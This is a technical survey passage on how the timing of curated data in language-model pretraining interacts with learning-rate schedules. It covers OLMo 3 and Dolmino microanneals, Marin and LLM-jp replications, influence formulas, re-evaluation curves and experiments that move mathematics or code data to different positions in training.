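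For OLMo 3, Ai2 added a web-only baseline to its tests of candidate data. Ettinger and colleagues describe a standard microanneal that trains on five billion tokens from the candidate source and five billion from the web, which they compare with training on ten billion tokens of web text alone. They made exceptions to this setup, and still reported the mathematics results against the checkpoint before annealing. They tested 25 mathematics sources in 80 microanneals and kept five of the sources.

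OLMo 3 has 7B and 32B models, pretrained on 5.9 and 5.5 trillion tokens respectively. Midtraining used 100 billion tokens for the 7B model and 200 billion for the 32B model, because the 32B model is an average of two runs. Web pages and scientific PDFs now make up only a third of the mix. Synthetic mathematics and code each make up about a fifth, question-and-answer texts 14%, and instruction data 6%. Another 8% is thinking traces, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering.

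With a proper baseline, the microanneals showed that some datasets raised one benchmark score and lowered another. A set of multiple-choice questions rewritten from Reddit discussions raised MMLU from 55.6 to 58.8 compared with web text, but GSM8K fell from 22.4 to 21.2. Synthetic reasoning data raised GSM8K from 18.4 to 26.8 and the programming test HumanEval from 7.9 to 19.5, but lowered MMLU from 55.2 to 53.7. Of five subsets of Nvidia's synthetic web data, only the question-and-answer pairs were worth including, and the other four did worse than natural text.

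A data source that helps on its own may add nothing when combined with ten others, or may displace useful data. Ai2 therefore ran five rounds of integration tests alongside the microanneals. Each round was a full 100-billion-token anneal on a candidate mix, with the model evaluated before and after brief supervised fine-tuning. Between the first and fifth rounds, the base model's average score rose from 49.7 to 53.1, and the average after fine-tuning rose from 35.2 to 37.3. The third round gained a point before fine-tuning but only 0.1 after.

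Full-length anneals also exposed how far the domains compete for space. Ettinger and colleagues compared the final mix with two deliberately lopsided ones:

| Mix | Mathematics | Code | Multiple choice outside science | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, questions and instructions only | 27.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| Mostly mathematics, code and thinking traces | 60.8 | 35.6 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
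| Final mix | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

Leaving out mathematics and code lowered the mathematics score by about 30 points and the code score by about 19, with almost no gain on the other tests. Leaving out questions and instructions raised the mathematics and code scores by a few points and lowered the others by seven or eight. The learning-rate schedule and number of tokens were the same throughout, so the late data clearly affect which tests the finished model does well on.

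Another test compared mixes of equal length with and without instruction data and thinking traces. Ai2 had included this material to prepare the model for post-training, but it also raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7.

A formatting mistake can affect results as much as the choice of data. In one microanneal, the instruction data contained the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, which had not appeared in pretraining. The annealed model then produced these tokens in its answers, the scoring program could not read the answers, and GSM8K fell from 49.4 to 0. With the same template written in ordinary text, the score was 46.0. Ai2 removed the template. This is a clear case of a late, small and unintended change in behaviour, though an output habit is much simpler than a disposition.

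Ai2 also searched the midtraining data for test questions. It focused on this stage because earlier studies suggested that models memorise data most strongly when they see it near the end of training. Some test sets had leaked in full. In a matched pair of 100-billion-token anneals, removing the leaked material lowered several scores, including those on DROP and the reading test SQuAD. Part of that drop may come from losing legitimate training examples, which Ai2 also removed. GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model trained on the cleaned data did better on it.

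Midtraining raised the released 7B model's mathematics average from 23.5 to 59.8 and the 32B model's from 48.4 to 69.7. A third stage, which extended the context window, drew two-thirds of its tokens from the midtraining mix as replay, but the averages still fell to 54.4 and 61.4. The 7B model lost about 15% of its midtraining gain and the 32B model nearly 40%, after only 50 and 100 billion further tokens respectively. The third stage also changed how the model encodes word positions, so overwriting by new data may not be the only cause. But a gain made late in training can evidently shrink quickly, even when most of the later data come from the same mix.

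### The same data in other models

Ai2 designed Dolmino around the weaknesses of its own model, but Eguchi, Hosokara and Nakayama (2025) also tried it on two models from LLM-jp, a Japanese project for open language models. The models had 1.3 and 7.7 billion parameters and had been trained on 19.5 trillion tokens of English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. After averaging several runs, GSM8K scores rose from 1.17% to 30.17% for the smaller model and from 14.86% to 59.06% for the larger. These are the best of six settings for each size, but the effect clearly does not depend on anything peculiar to OLMo 2.

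The six settings varied the amount of data (50, 100 or 300 billion tokens) and the learning rate, which either fell linearly to zero or stayed at its final pretraining value. The constant rate usually gave better results. With 50 billion tokens, the 7.7B model reached 51.25% on GSM8K at a constant rate and 46.85% with decay. So curated data can have a large effect late in training even if the learning rate does not fall. But the constant rate was already low, so the experiment does not show how well Dolmino would work at a high rate.

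More data made the larger model worse at GSM8K. With 300 billion tokens, it scored only 34.04% with decay and 17.74% at the constant rate, although it had trained on four times as much of the mathematics. Mathematics made up 14% of that mix instead of 20%, but this change seems too small to undo most of the gain. Eguchi and colleagues don't explain the drop. Too many repeats alone cannot explain it, because the smaller model did best with 300 billion tokens.

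Researchers at Marin, an open project at Stanford, ran microanneals on an 8B model with about 70% ordinary data and 30% from a reputable source, such as Wikipedia or scientific papers. None beat a control run on ordinary data until they added FLAN. The best mix was 70% ordinary data, 15% FLAN and 15% from the source under test, while a mix with 30% FLAN and none of the source under test did worse than the control. The researchers think papers and encyclopaedias contain fewer questions with answers than the wider web, so swapping them in removes practice the model needs for benchmarks. This agrees with Ai2's result for filtered web text, and with Liu and colleagues' finding that resemblance to the task predicts the gain better than quality does.

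*Different Data Ablations on Cooldown Annealing*, another write-up from the project, isolates the effect of the text's form more closely. The researchers rewrote science pages as questions and answers and made them 30% of a 50-billion-token anneal. The write-up reports a gain of about two points over an all-web control on the science parts of MMLU. The 15 billion rewritten tokens did about as well as 40 billion tokens of the original pages in a run twice as long.

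Marin's 8B model also shows how Dolmino's mathematics data affects performance without learning-rate decay. The model's first annealing phase left out the synthetic mathematics, and it finished at 50.9 on GSM8K. The researchers then added the missing sources and continued training at the final learning rate of that phase, 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. One such run, *Tootsie 8B dessert v2 ("fiery-hippo")*, lasted another 200 billion tokens. With the mathematics data, GSM8K reached 61.1, while FLAN no longer helped on MMLU. The learning rate was low for Marin but more than half of OLMo 2 7B's peak rate, so the GSM8K gain did not need a rate near zero.

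Marin annealed its 32B model twice from the same checkpoint, with the same schedule and about 1.07 trillion tokens each time. The model scored 54.7 on GSM8K with Dolmino's mathematics data and 69.1 with a different collection. The gap is not a fair measure of Dolmino's quality, because the second run also had better shuffling and the first had accidentally trained on GSM8K test problems included in the Dolmino files. Those problems were formatted differently from the usual evaluation prompt, which the researchers believe made the model worse at the usual format.

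The leak raises a doubt about OLMo 2's own GSM8K scores. Eguchi and colleagues point out that Ai2's published document count for the GSM8K source includes the test problems, but say that Ai2 used only the smaller training split to train the model. The doubt is also less pressing because TinyGSM-MIND alone brought the score to 65.5 in the microanneals.

Marin's researchers write in *#934 Phoenix Cooldown Mix Ablation* that their earlier experiments had not carefully controlled for the effects of changing the data mix mid-run.

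### No run with the same tokens spread out

None of these experiments compares late placement with spreading the same tokens over the whole run, and nobody trained a model on Dolmino's mathematics from the beginning. Ai2 and Marin replaced the curated data at the end with ordinary data, which tests the effect of curation. LLM-jp kept the late data fixed and changed the learning rate, which provides two of the four runs needed to test the claim about the learning rate.

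OLMo 2 does not provide such a comparison, because the mathematical texts in its pretraining mix differ from those in Dolmino. The pretraining mix already contained 24 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and formal proofs, more than twice the size of Dolmino's mathematics set, and the 7B model scored only 24.1 on GSM8K after training on them. But the contrast between the two sets could come entirely from the kind of data. In the TinyGSM microanneals, the same kind of problem lowered the score in one form and more than doubled it in another.

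The missing run, with the mathematics spread over OLMo 2 7B's pretraining, would take about eighty times as many tokens as one 50-billion-token anneal, which is probably why developers test what to put at the end and take the position for granted. This may be enough for their purpose, since late placement demonstrably works and lets them choose the data last. But these tests do not establish that a token counts for more because it comes late. The re-evaluation curve, which Bergsma, Dey and Hestness also predict for OLMo 2 13B, can be used to investigate that question without a second pretraining run.

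## Measuring what each stage of training leaves in the finished model

To study timing, researchers can use the re-evaluation curve or calculate how much the finished model would change if one training step had omitted one example. The calculation treats the learning rate at that step and the amount of later training as separate factors.

### The effect of removing one example

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, derive the effect for plain gradient descent, without AdamW's rescaling of gradients. Take a run of n steps in which the model saw a certain example at step t. The example's share of the update was −ηₜgₜ, where gₜ is the gradient of the loss on that example. Without it, the weights after step t would differ by

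δₜ = ηₜgₜ

From then on, both versions of the run train on the same batches, but their gradients differ slightly because their weights do. As long as the gap δ is small, the gradients differ by Hδ. The Hessian matrix H describes the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Each later step k therefore changes the gap to

δₖ = (I − ηₖHₖ) δₖ₋₁

where I is the identity matrix. At the end of the run, the effect on a test text depends on how well the remaining gap lines up with g\*, the gradient of the loss on that text. Putting the steps together gives

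L(without the example) − L(with it) ≈ g\* · (I − ηₙHₙ) ⋯ (I − ηₜ₊₁Hₜ₊₁) ηₜgₜ

If the result is positive, the example lowered the test loss.

A higher learning rate at step t makes the example seen at that step change the weights more, but higher rates at later steps erase more of that change. This is because training with or without the example moves the weights toward the same minimum of the loss, and the two runs converge faster when the steps are large or the loss is steeply curved. The remaining change matters only to the extent that it moves the weights in a direction that affects the loss on the test text.

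Everything in the formula except g\* depends only on the training run. Wang and colleagues compute the rest of the formula once for each training example and call the result the example's data value embedding. They then need only multiply this vector by g\* to find the example's influence on any test text. To compute the embeddings, they work backwards from the last training step, approximate the curvature from the gradients themselves, and compress each layer's gradients to about a thousand numbers.

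Under their approximation, an example loses influence mainly when later examples have similar gradients. For instance, an early text about quantum computing loses much of its influence if many more texts on the subject follow.

They checked the estimates by retraining small image classifiers on handwritten digits, leaving out 100 examples one at a time. For a small convolutional network, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.82 when they removed an example from one of the ten passes over the data, and 0.68 when they removed it from all ten. They did not repeat this check on a language model.

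### A five-step example

The formula is easier to follow for a model with one parameter, where the curvature is a single number, h. Suppose five training steps have learning rates of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, h is always 1, and every example matches the test text equally well. The weight of step 3 in the final model is then 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.216.

| Step | Falling rate | Weight, curvature 1 | Weight divided by rate | Weight, curvature 0 | Weight at a constant rate of 0.3, curvature 1 |
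|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.151 | 0.302 | 0.5 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.202 | 0.504 | 0.4 | 0.103 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.720 | 0.3 | 0.147 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.180 | 0.900 | 0.2 | 0.210 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.1 | 0.300 |

With the falling rate, the third step has the most effect on the finished model. The first step made the largest update, but later steps erased most of it, while the fifth step's update was fully kept but small. At a constant rate, the weights rise to 0.3 at the last step, so later data count more even without annealing. With zero curvature, nothing is erased and the weights follow the learning rate, so the earliest data count most when the rate falls.

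The weight grows from one step to the next as long as 1/η increases by less than h. Here 1/η goes from 2 to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, so the weight peaks at step 3. Late data therefore still have more weight under a gentle decline in the learning rate, but 1/η increases very fast as the rate nears zero, so the last steps of a full decay have less weight. In this simple model, the falling rate reduces the advantage that late data would otherwise have.

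### The same coefficients in AdamW

AdamW gives rise to the same pattern by another route. At every step, it multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the weight-decay setting (usually 0.1), and then adds the new update. By the end of the run, all the later steps have shrunk the update from step t. Bergsma and colleagues therefore describe the final weights as an average of all past updates, in which the update from step t has the coefficient

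cₜ = ηₜλ (1 − ηₜ₊₁λ)(1 − ηₜ₊₂λ) ⋯ (1 − ηₙλ)

This is the weight from the five-step example with λ in place of the curvature, apart from the constant factor λ. With the same falling learning rates and λ = 1, the coefficients are again 0.151, 0.202, 0.216, 0.180 and 0.100. The coefficient on the starting weights is 0.151, which brings the total to 1.

In practice, ηλ is far smaller. At a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.1, the average covers roughly the last 1/(ηλ) = 5,000 steps.

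Weight decay and curvature erase past updates through the same algebra, but weight decay shrinks every update equally, regardless of what the model learned from it, while curvature erases an update only in the directions in which later data pull the weights. Both operate in a real training run. AdamW also rescales each gradient using a record of earlier ones, which the derivation omits. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) extends the estimate for single examples to include this rescaling, and describes the rescaling as missing from all earlier methods of this kind.

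### Influence across a whole run

Wang and colleagues applied their estimate to Pythia-410M, an open research model, which they trained on 1% of a text collection called the Pile. They warmed the learning rate up over 2,000 steps and then lowered it on a cosine schedule. The influence of batches on the final loss was very high briefly at the start of training, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end.

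The rise at the end is in each batch's influence divided by its learning rate, so it does not support saving the best data until last. In the five-step example, the same division gives 0.302, 0.504, 0.720, 0.900 and 1.000, which rises to the last step even though the actual weights peak at step 3. Dividing by the rate leaves only the effect of erasure by later steps, which is always smallest for the last batch. The third phase is therefore good evidence for recency but not for the claim that data in the annealing phase leave the most behind.

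A second experiment avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M while selecting batches whose gradients matched those of held-out text. Selecting batches this way only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked nearly as well as doing it throughout training. Selection apparently matters less between those steps, though the period after step 20,000 is much longer than a typical annealing phase.

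The high influence at the start is disputed. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness find in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* that a finished model has kept almost nothing specific from its earliest batches. Both findings could be true, because an early batch may help to set the general course of training, and so affect the loss on all kinds of text, even if the model predicts that batch no better than unseen text.

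*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) defines an example's contribution as the amount by which its update reduces the squared distance between the current weights and the final ones, so no test text has to be chosen. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000 and then declined. Near the end of training, 8 to 10% of examples pushed the weights away from their final values, compared with about 1% or less for most of the run before step 70,000.

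Late data can matter a lot despite these numbers. The contributions of all steps add up to the total squared distance travelled, and a step near the end can remove only the small distance left. But a small move can still change behaviour a great deal. For example, 576 million tokens more than doubled OLMo 2's score on the GSM8K sample.

Nishida and colleagues also found that literary texts were relatively prominent among the top contributors early in training, and texts on science and computing later. They take this as some support for the custom of adding mathematics and code late. The pattern was broadly similar across 18 Pythia runs, but it did not appear consistently when they instead measured influence on the loss for particular kinds of text. They did not test whether training a model with the data in a different order would improve it.

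### The re-evaluation curve

The re-evaluation curve measures retention more directly, as the finished model's loss on each batch it trained on:

R(t) = L(Bₜ; θₙ)

where Bₜ is the batch from step t and θₙ the final weights. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness draw all batches from the same mix in random order, so none is harder than the others on average, and any slope in the curve must come from timing. If the model had retained everything equally well, the curve would be flat. In practice, its loss on the earliest batches is about the same as on unseen text, and somewhere later the curve dips into a valley.

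The position of the valley depends on the learning-rate schedule. Bergsma and colleagues compared models of 610 million parameters, each trained on 80 tokens per parameter. Models whose learning rate stayed constant or fell to a tenth of its peak fitted the last batches much more closely than earlier ones. When the rate fell to zero, the model did best on batches from slightly before the end. In the five-step example, the peak likewise comes at the last step under a constant rate and earlier under decay.

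For a given schedule, the main control is what Bergsma, Dey and Hestness call the AdamW timescale:

τ = B / (ηλD)

Here B is the batch size in tokens, D is the total number of training tokens and η is the peak learning rate. The timescale τ is the fraction of the run over which AdamW effectively averages its updates. A larger τ moves the valley earlier, and a smaller τ makes it narrower and deeper.

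They computed nearly 600 curves to test this. Changes to the batch size, learning rate or weight decay had the same effect on the curve's shape when they changed τ by the same amount. At the same τ and number of tokens per parameter, a 3.3-billion-parameter model had nearly the same curve as a 111-million-parameter model, although training it took about a thousand times as much computation. More tokens per parameter made the valley shallower, perhaps because a model learns less from each batch as training goes on. AdamW's momentum settings hardly affected the shape.

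Since a developer needs the curve before training and not after it, they also propose a formula for predicting its shape:

R̂(s) = 1 − √c(s) · sᵐ

where s is the fraction of the run completed and c(s) is AdamW's coefficient at that point, rescaled. The factor sᵐ reduces the value of early updates further. An update computed for one state of the model becomes less useful as the rest of the weights change, and AdamW's coefficients do not capture this. They call the effect minimizer drift.

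The exponent m depends on τ and on the number of tokens per parameter. When fitted to the smallest models, this relation predicted the curves of models up to thirty times larger, with a correlation of about 98% between predicted and actual shapes. With the same m for every run, the correlation was only 84%.

### The same code data in ten positions

The re-evaluation curve shows which parts of its training a model retains best, and Bergsma, Dey and Hestness tested whether data also helps most when placed there. They trained models of 610 million parameters on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a mix with 30% code, placing the code mix in a different tenth of the run each time. They did this under three learning-rate schedules, for a total of 30 models, and measured each model's loss on held-out text from the code mix.

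Under each schedule, the best tenth was the one with the lowest average re-evaluation loss:

- When the rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the run, the best position was before the drop. The ordinary training loss fell steeply after the drop, which makes that stretch look like the natural place for good data, but the code mix did less there.
- When the rate fell linearly to zero, the last tenth was best, although the curve turned up again at the very end.
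- The result also held when the rate fell linearly to a tenth of its peak.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness also trained models with the code mix spread evenly over the whole run, a comparison the OLMo experiments lacked. Only the best of the ten positions gave a lower loss than spreading it evenly. So with decay to zero, late placement beat spreading the same tokens, as the placement claim requires. With the early drop, putting the data last was no better than spreading it, and probably worse.

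Putting the code mix in the best position also worsened the loss on general text the most, because it displaced general text from the place where the model would have retained it best. That part of training has room for only a limited amount of data, so a developer who fills it with one kind has to leave out some of another.

This experiment also shows how much the prediction depends on the drift term. The published settings of the decay-to-zero runs give a τ of about 0.10. With that value, AdamW's coefficients peak with about 30% of the run left, but the data worked best in the last tenth. A developer who considered only weight decay would therefore have placed the code mix far too early. Most of the advantage of late placement in these runs must come from the other kind of erasure, in which later training overwrites what earlier data taught.

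### Continued pretraining and published recipes

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness then tried the method on a model of 3.9 billion parameters that had finished training on 900 billion tokens, with its learning rate already at zero. They raised the rate, lowered it to zero over another 18 billion tokens of the same data mix, and inserted 1.3 billion tokens with extra mathematics either halfway through or at the end. At all three peak rates they tried, inserting these tokens halfway through gave a lower loss on held-out mathematical web pages.

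If the learning rate falls linearly, it averages only about 4% of its peak over the last 1.3 billion tokens, compared with about half of its peak at the midpoint. The experiment is good evidence against putting a very small dataset in the final steps of a full decay, but it provides little evidence about an annealing phase that begins at a higher rate.

At the highest peak learning rate, the model was worse at mathematics after the continued pretraining than before it, even with the data in the better position. Inserting the data about 97% of the way through the original run worked as well as the best continued run and needed no extra training.

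They predicted curves for other published models besides Llama 3 405B. In 2024, Feng and colleagues at Nvidia tested when to switch to a high-quality mix and got the best results by using it for the last 40% of training. The predicted valley covers about the same stretch. For OLMo 2 13B, the predicted valley is much narrower and fits the last 5.7% of training (counting only the longest of the parallel runs), when Ai2 used its curated mix.

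The prediction's agreement with Feng and colleagues is more convincing than its agreement with OLMo 2 13B, because Feng and colleagues compared different starting points. For OLMo 2 13B, the prediction matches Ai2's choice, but Ai2 did not test whether a longer or earlier phase would have been better.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness also discuss Nemotron-4, an Nvidia model with 15 billion parameters, as a case in which the falling learning rate itself probably produced much of a late gain. Nvidia had ended pretraining at a tenth of the peak rate. Training on another 300 billion tokens of the same kinds of data, with the rate decaying to zero, raised the model's average benchmark score from 48.9 to 51.5. Those tokens amounted to less than 4% of the original run.

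### Forgetting without weight decay

If later training overwrites earlier data even without weight decay, a model trained with weight decay set to zero should forget too. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report such runs in *Octen-WebGR*. Their models learn to answer a search query with the identifier of the right web page, out of as many as 201 million. They train on about a billion query-page pairs and see most of them only a few times.

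Forgetting depended on the sum of the learning rate over all the steps after the model last saw a pair. In one training round, the right page stayed among the model's top ten answers until this sum reached about 0.29. It had dropped out of the top ten for half of the pairs by 0.42, and for nearly all by 0.56. The number of steps was a poor predictor of forgetting, since pairs followed by 5,900 steps at a low rate were remembered as well as more recent ones. The influence formula predicts this, because for small learning rates the product of its later factors depends almost entirely on that sum.

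Xu and colleagues could also separate how much the model learns from a pair at first from how much later training erases. They compared two versions of a later round that used the same data in the same order and had almost the same total learning rate remaining after certain pairs. Accuracy on those pairs' pages rose by 6.2 points when the model trained on them at 79% of the peak rate, but by only 0.3 points at 35%. The gains differed by a far larger ratio than the rates did, though a score that counts only first-place answers can exaggerate a moderate difference. The model learned almost nothing from pairs it trained on at a fifth of the peak rate or less.

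Xu and colleagues advise showing the most important pairs late, but while the learning rate is still at least a quarter of its peak. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* reports a similar result for midtraining, where decay works best if it begins well after the curated data are introduced. But Xu and colleagues had only one run for each setting, and looking up web pages is a narrower task than ordinary pretraining, so their thresholds may not carry over to other models.

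### Whether the best-remembered data are the most useful

A re-evaluation curve measures how a batch affects the model's loss on that same batch, so the test text and the training text in the influence formula are identical. Developers care about the effect on other text, which can be different.

The clearest example comes from Xu and colleagues, who showed a 600-million-parameter model the same pairs 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. Going from 2 to 16 repetitions raised its accuracy on the queries it had trained on from 20.5% to 67.4%. Its accuracy on new queries for the same collection of pages fell from 17.9% to 14.5%, barely above the 13.7% it scored before training on these pages.

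In another test, each page got 16 training examples at the same positions in the run. The model answered 18.6% of new queries correctly when the examples were two queries repeated eight times each, and 30.6% when they were 16 different queries. Since the timing was the same, the difference came from the variety of the queries.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness found a related problem when they compared schedules. A lower re-evaluation loss went with a lower loss on held-out code within a single schedule, but often not across schedules. In the run whose learning rate decayed to a tenth of its peak, the last tenth of training had a higher re-evaluation loss than many positions in the decay-to-zero run, yet the code mix helped more when placed there. In the continued pretraining of the 3.9-billion-parameter model, a high learning rate made the model fit the inserted mathematics very well without a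 matching gain on held-out mathematics.

They suggest that the model may memorise in some settings and learn general patterns in others, but they have not tested this. Their curves can therefore help a developer choose a position once the schedule is fixed, but not choose the schedule.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that data that has strongly influenced a model so far may not be the best data for training it further, and that influence measures should be judged by whether they lead to better training decisions for the same compute. By that standard, the placement experiment with 30 models is stronger evidence than any of the curves, because it measured the loss on new text after moving the data.

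Even that experiment covers only one kind of curated data. About 70% of the code mix came from the same sorts of sources as the general text, so later general text would have overwritten much of it at the usual pace. According to the influence formula, the effect of data unlike anything later in the run should fade more slowly, and such data could be best placed earlier, when the learning rate is higher. Documents about how an AI system should behave may be one example, since ordinary web text contains little like them.

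## Experiments that vary data placement and learning rate together

In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness placed a code mix at ten different positions in training, but the learning rate fell in all three of their schedules. Testing whether the fall itself matters also requires runs at a constant rate. Luo and colleagues compared falling and constant rates using sorted web text, and *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* describes the same comparison with a fixed amount of mathematics data moved to different positions.

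### Sorting web text from worst to best

Luo and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the same 30 billion tokens from DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages. A classifier had scored each document by its resemblance to good instruction data and popular explanations on Reddit. Some models received the documents in random order and others from the lowest score to the highest.

With the learning rate constant at 3 × 10⁻³, sorting the training documents in ascending order of score clearly lowered the loss on high-scoring held-out documents. Luo and colleagues then tried decays covering up to 37% of the run and final rates as low as 10⁻⁵. The advantage of sorting shrank as the decay became longer or the final rate lower, until it nearly disappeared. Sorting places the best documents where the learning rate is lowest, while random order spreads them across the whole schedule.

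They propose two remedies. One is to stop the decay at about a third of the peak rate. The other is to keep the rate constant and average the weights of the last six checkpoints, which cancels noise without shrinking the updates. Their average scores on eight benchmarks were:

| Learning rate | Random order | Worst to best | Gain from sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay | 49.13 | 49.73 | +0.60 |
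| WSD | 50.56 | 50.34 | −0.22 |
| Constant, with averaged checkpoints | 49.94 | 50.95 | +1.01 |

Sorting with averaged checkpoints beat the best conventional run by only 0.39 points. Each setting has only one score, so small differences may be noise. For instance, sorting did better under cosine decay than under WSD on these benchmarks, but worse on held-out loss. The steady trend in held-out loss is stronger evidence than the benchmark scores.

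The gain was larger in a midtraining experiment that used 29 billion tokens of lower-quality web text, then 5 billion from DCLM. Sorting everything, keeping the learning rate constant and averaging checkpoints gave a score of 48.69, against 47.49 for random order with decay. The best combination, with a moderate decay, gained about 1.7 points. Sorting only the final 5 billion tokens gave no gain (47.45), while sorting each stage separately gave the full 1.2 points. The order of the lower-quality text evidently mattered too, so the learning rate when the model sees the best documents cannot be the whole explanation. Luo and colleagues suggest that sorting places harmful documents early enough for the model to forget them.

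They also prove a version of the conflict for a toy problem with two weights. Each of M examples gives useful information about one weight and only noise about the other, and the examples are sorted so that later ones lie closer to the best value. If the learning rate decays over the last tenth of the run, the loss stays high no matter how long the run is. If the decay covers only about M^(2/3) steps, the loss falls in proportion to M^(−2/3), and averaging that many checkpoints at a constant rate does about as well. Because the problem assumes that the last examples are the most useful, it shows the harm of decaying too early but not whether sorting helps with real text.

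### Moving a fixed amount of mathematics

Luo and colleagues reordered documents of broadly the same kind, whereas developers usually add a different kind of data at the end of training. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* reports more than 250 runs that add different data this way, on two models. Before these runs, the researchers trained a dense model with 630 million parameters on 200 billion DCLM tokens and a mixture-of-experts model with three billion total parameters on 40 billion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model sends each token through 8 of 64 small subnetworks in every layer.

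The researchers then continued training the dense model for 21 billion tokens. FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, made up 10%, 25% or 47.75% of these tokens, and DCLM made up the rest. For each percentage, they varied only the timing of the FineMath data and the learning-rate schedule. No run repeated any FineMath data.

In a two-stage schedule, the model trains first on web text, then on a mix with a fixed share γ of mathematics. If mathematics makes up a fraction α of a continued run of T steps, the switch comes at step T(1 − α/γ). When α is 10%, the second stage fills the last tenth of the run if it is all mathematics, the last half if γ is 20%, and the whole run if γ is 10%. In a gradual schedule, the share rises linearly from zero to γ, so the mathematics has to start earlier, at step T(1 − 2α/γ), to reach the same total.

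The researchers combined these data schedules with three learning-rate regimes:

- Constant: the rate stays at its peak.
- Full decay: the rate falls linearly to a fiftieth of its peak over the whole continued run, whatever the data schedule.
- Matched decay: the rate makes the same fall but starts only when the mathematics enters.

The table gives the dense model's lowest loss on held-out mathematics among the two-stage schedules, with the best final share of mathematics in brackets.

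| Mathematics budget | Constant | Full decay | Matched decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5420 (100%) | 1.6108 (20%) | 1.5394 (100%) |
| 25% | 1.4717 (100%) | 1.5024 (40%) | 1.4475 (100%) |
| 47.75% | 1.4217 (100%) | 1.4194 (70%) | 1.3826 (100%) |

Changing only the learning rate reversed the ranking of the data schedules. At the 10% budget under full decay, saving the mathematics for a pure final stage gave a loss of 1.6790, worse than the 1.6197 from mixing it evenly throughout training. At a constant learning rate, the loss fell as the mathematics was placed later and in purer form. The same reversal occurred in the mixture-of-experts model.

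Under full decay, mathematics trains at an average of about 7% of the peak learning rate when it is placed alone in the last tenth of the run, and at about 51% when it is mixed evenly throughout. Matched decay raises the average for the pure mathematics stage to 51% and lowers its loss to 1.5394, which is 0.08 lower than the even mix under full decay. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of placement, because the web text in the matched run also trained at a higher rate. But late placement still gives a lower loss in the constant-rate runs, where every token trains at the same rate.

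So late placement does help here, but full learning-rate decay hides the benefit. However, pure mathematics at the end is both more recent and more concentrated than a mix, so these runs do not separate the effect of recency from that of the higher share of mathematics. They also compare late placement with very late placement, because all the mathematics came in the last tenth of the dense model's 221 billion training tokens.

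Results from gradual schedules mostly fit this pattern. When a gradual and a sudden schedule both ended on pure mathematics at the 10% budget, the gradual one was better by 0.019 under full decay, because it used some mathematics earlier, but worse by 0.029 under matched decay. In the mixture-of-experts model, the sudden switch also made the load on the subnetworks much less balanced, a problem that a gradual change largely avoided.

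### When to start lowering the rate

Because matched decay usually beat a constant rate on the dense model but not on the mixture-of-experts model, the researchers looked for something in between. They fixed the data schedule and varied when the decay began, measuring its length as a percentage of the window from the first mathematics to the end of training. In all 19 series of runs, the best tested decay covered only the last 10 to 40% of that window. These are four of the series with two-stage schedules:

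| Model and curated data | Constant | Decay over the whole window | Best tested decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 10% mathematics | 1.5420 | 1.5394 | 1.5156 (last 40%) |
| Dense, 47.75% mathematics | 1.4217 | 1.3826 | 1.3690 (last 40%) |
| Mixture of experts, 25% mathematics | 1.5110 | 1.5225 | 1.4853 (last 20%) |
| Mixture of experts, 25% Python code | 0.9468 | 0.9594 | 0.9317 (last 20%) |

For gradual schedules, the best percentages were half as large, but the windows were twice as long, so the decay took about the same number of steps. Starting the decay too early increased the loss. With 10% mathematics, the dense model's loss was 1.5512 when the decay began slightly before the mathematics was introduced, which was worse than with no decay.

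The rule held across the tested settings, but the evidence for it is narrow. The researchers chose the schedules by their loss on held-out text of the same kind as the curated data, not by benchmarks or by behaviour after post-training. Every continued run started from a checkpoint at or near its peak learning rate, so the results do not show how best to add data to a finished model whose learning rate has already fallen.

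### A mathematical model of the reversal

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* explains the reversal with a model whose loss is quadratic, or bowl-shaped. The model has three groups of features: those shared by web text and mathematics, those specific to web text, and those specific to mathematics. Both kinds of text train the shared features equally, so the order of the data affects the mathematics loss only through the features specific to mathematics.

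The loss on those features stays above its minimum for two reasons. The weights are still some distance from their best values, and that distance depends on the sum of the learning rate over all mathematics steps. Every step, including those on web text, also adds random noise to the mathematics features, which only later mathematics steps can correct.

At a constant learning rate, the sum is the same for every order, so only the noise matters. Training only on mathematics at the end is then best, because it leaves the most mathematics training after each disturbance. When the rate falls, moving some mathematics earlier gives it larger steps and reduces the remaining distance, but leaves less mathematics to correct later noise.

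If the learning rate falls by more than about 37% over the run and the mathematics budget is not too large, a pure final stage is no longer best. For long runs with full decay, and under further assumptions about the features, the best schedule starts with web text, then mixes in a growing share of mathematics, and ends with mathematics alone.

The model also supports delaying the decay, at least for small mathematics budgets. A high learning rate at the start of the mathematics stage helps correct the noise built up during the long web stage, and a short decay then limits the noise from the last steps.

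In this model, web text can disturb the mathematics features but never trains them in a conflicting direction. Real web text can also overwrite earlier learning, which would make late placement more valuable than the model predicts.

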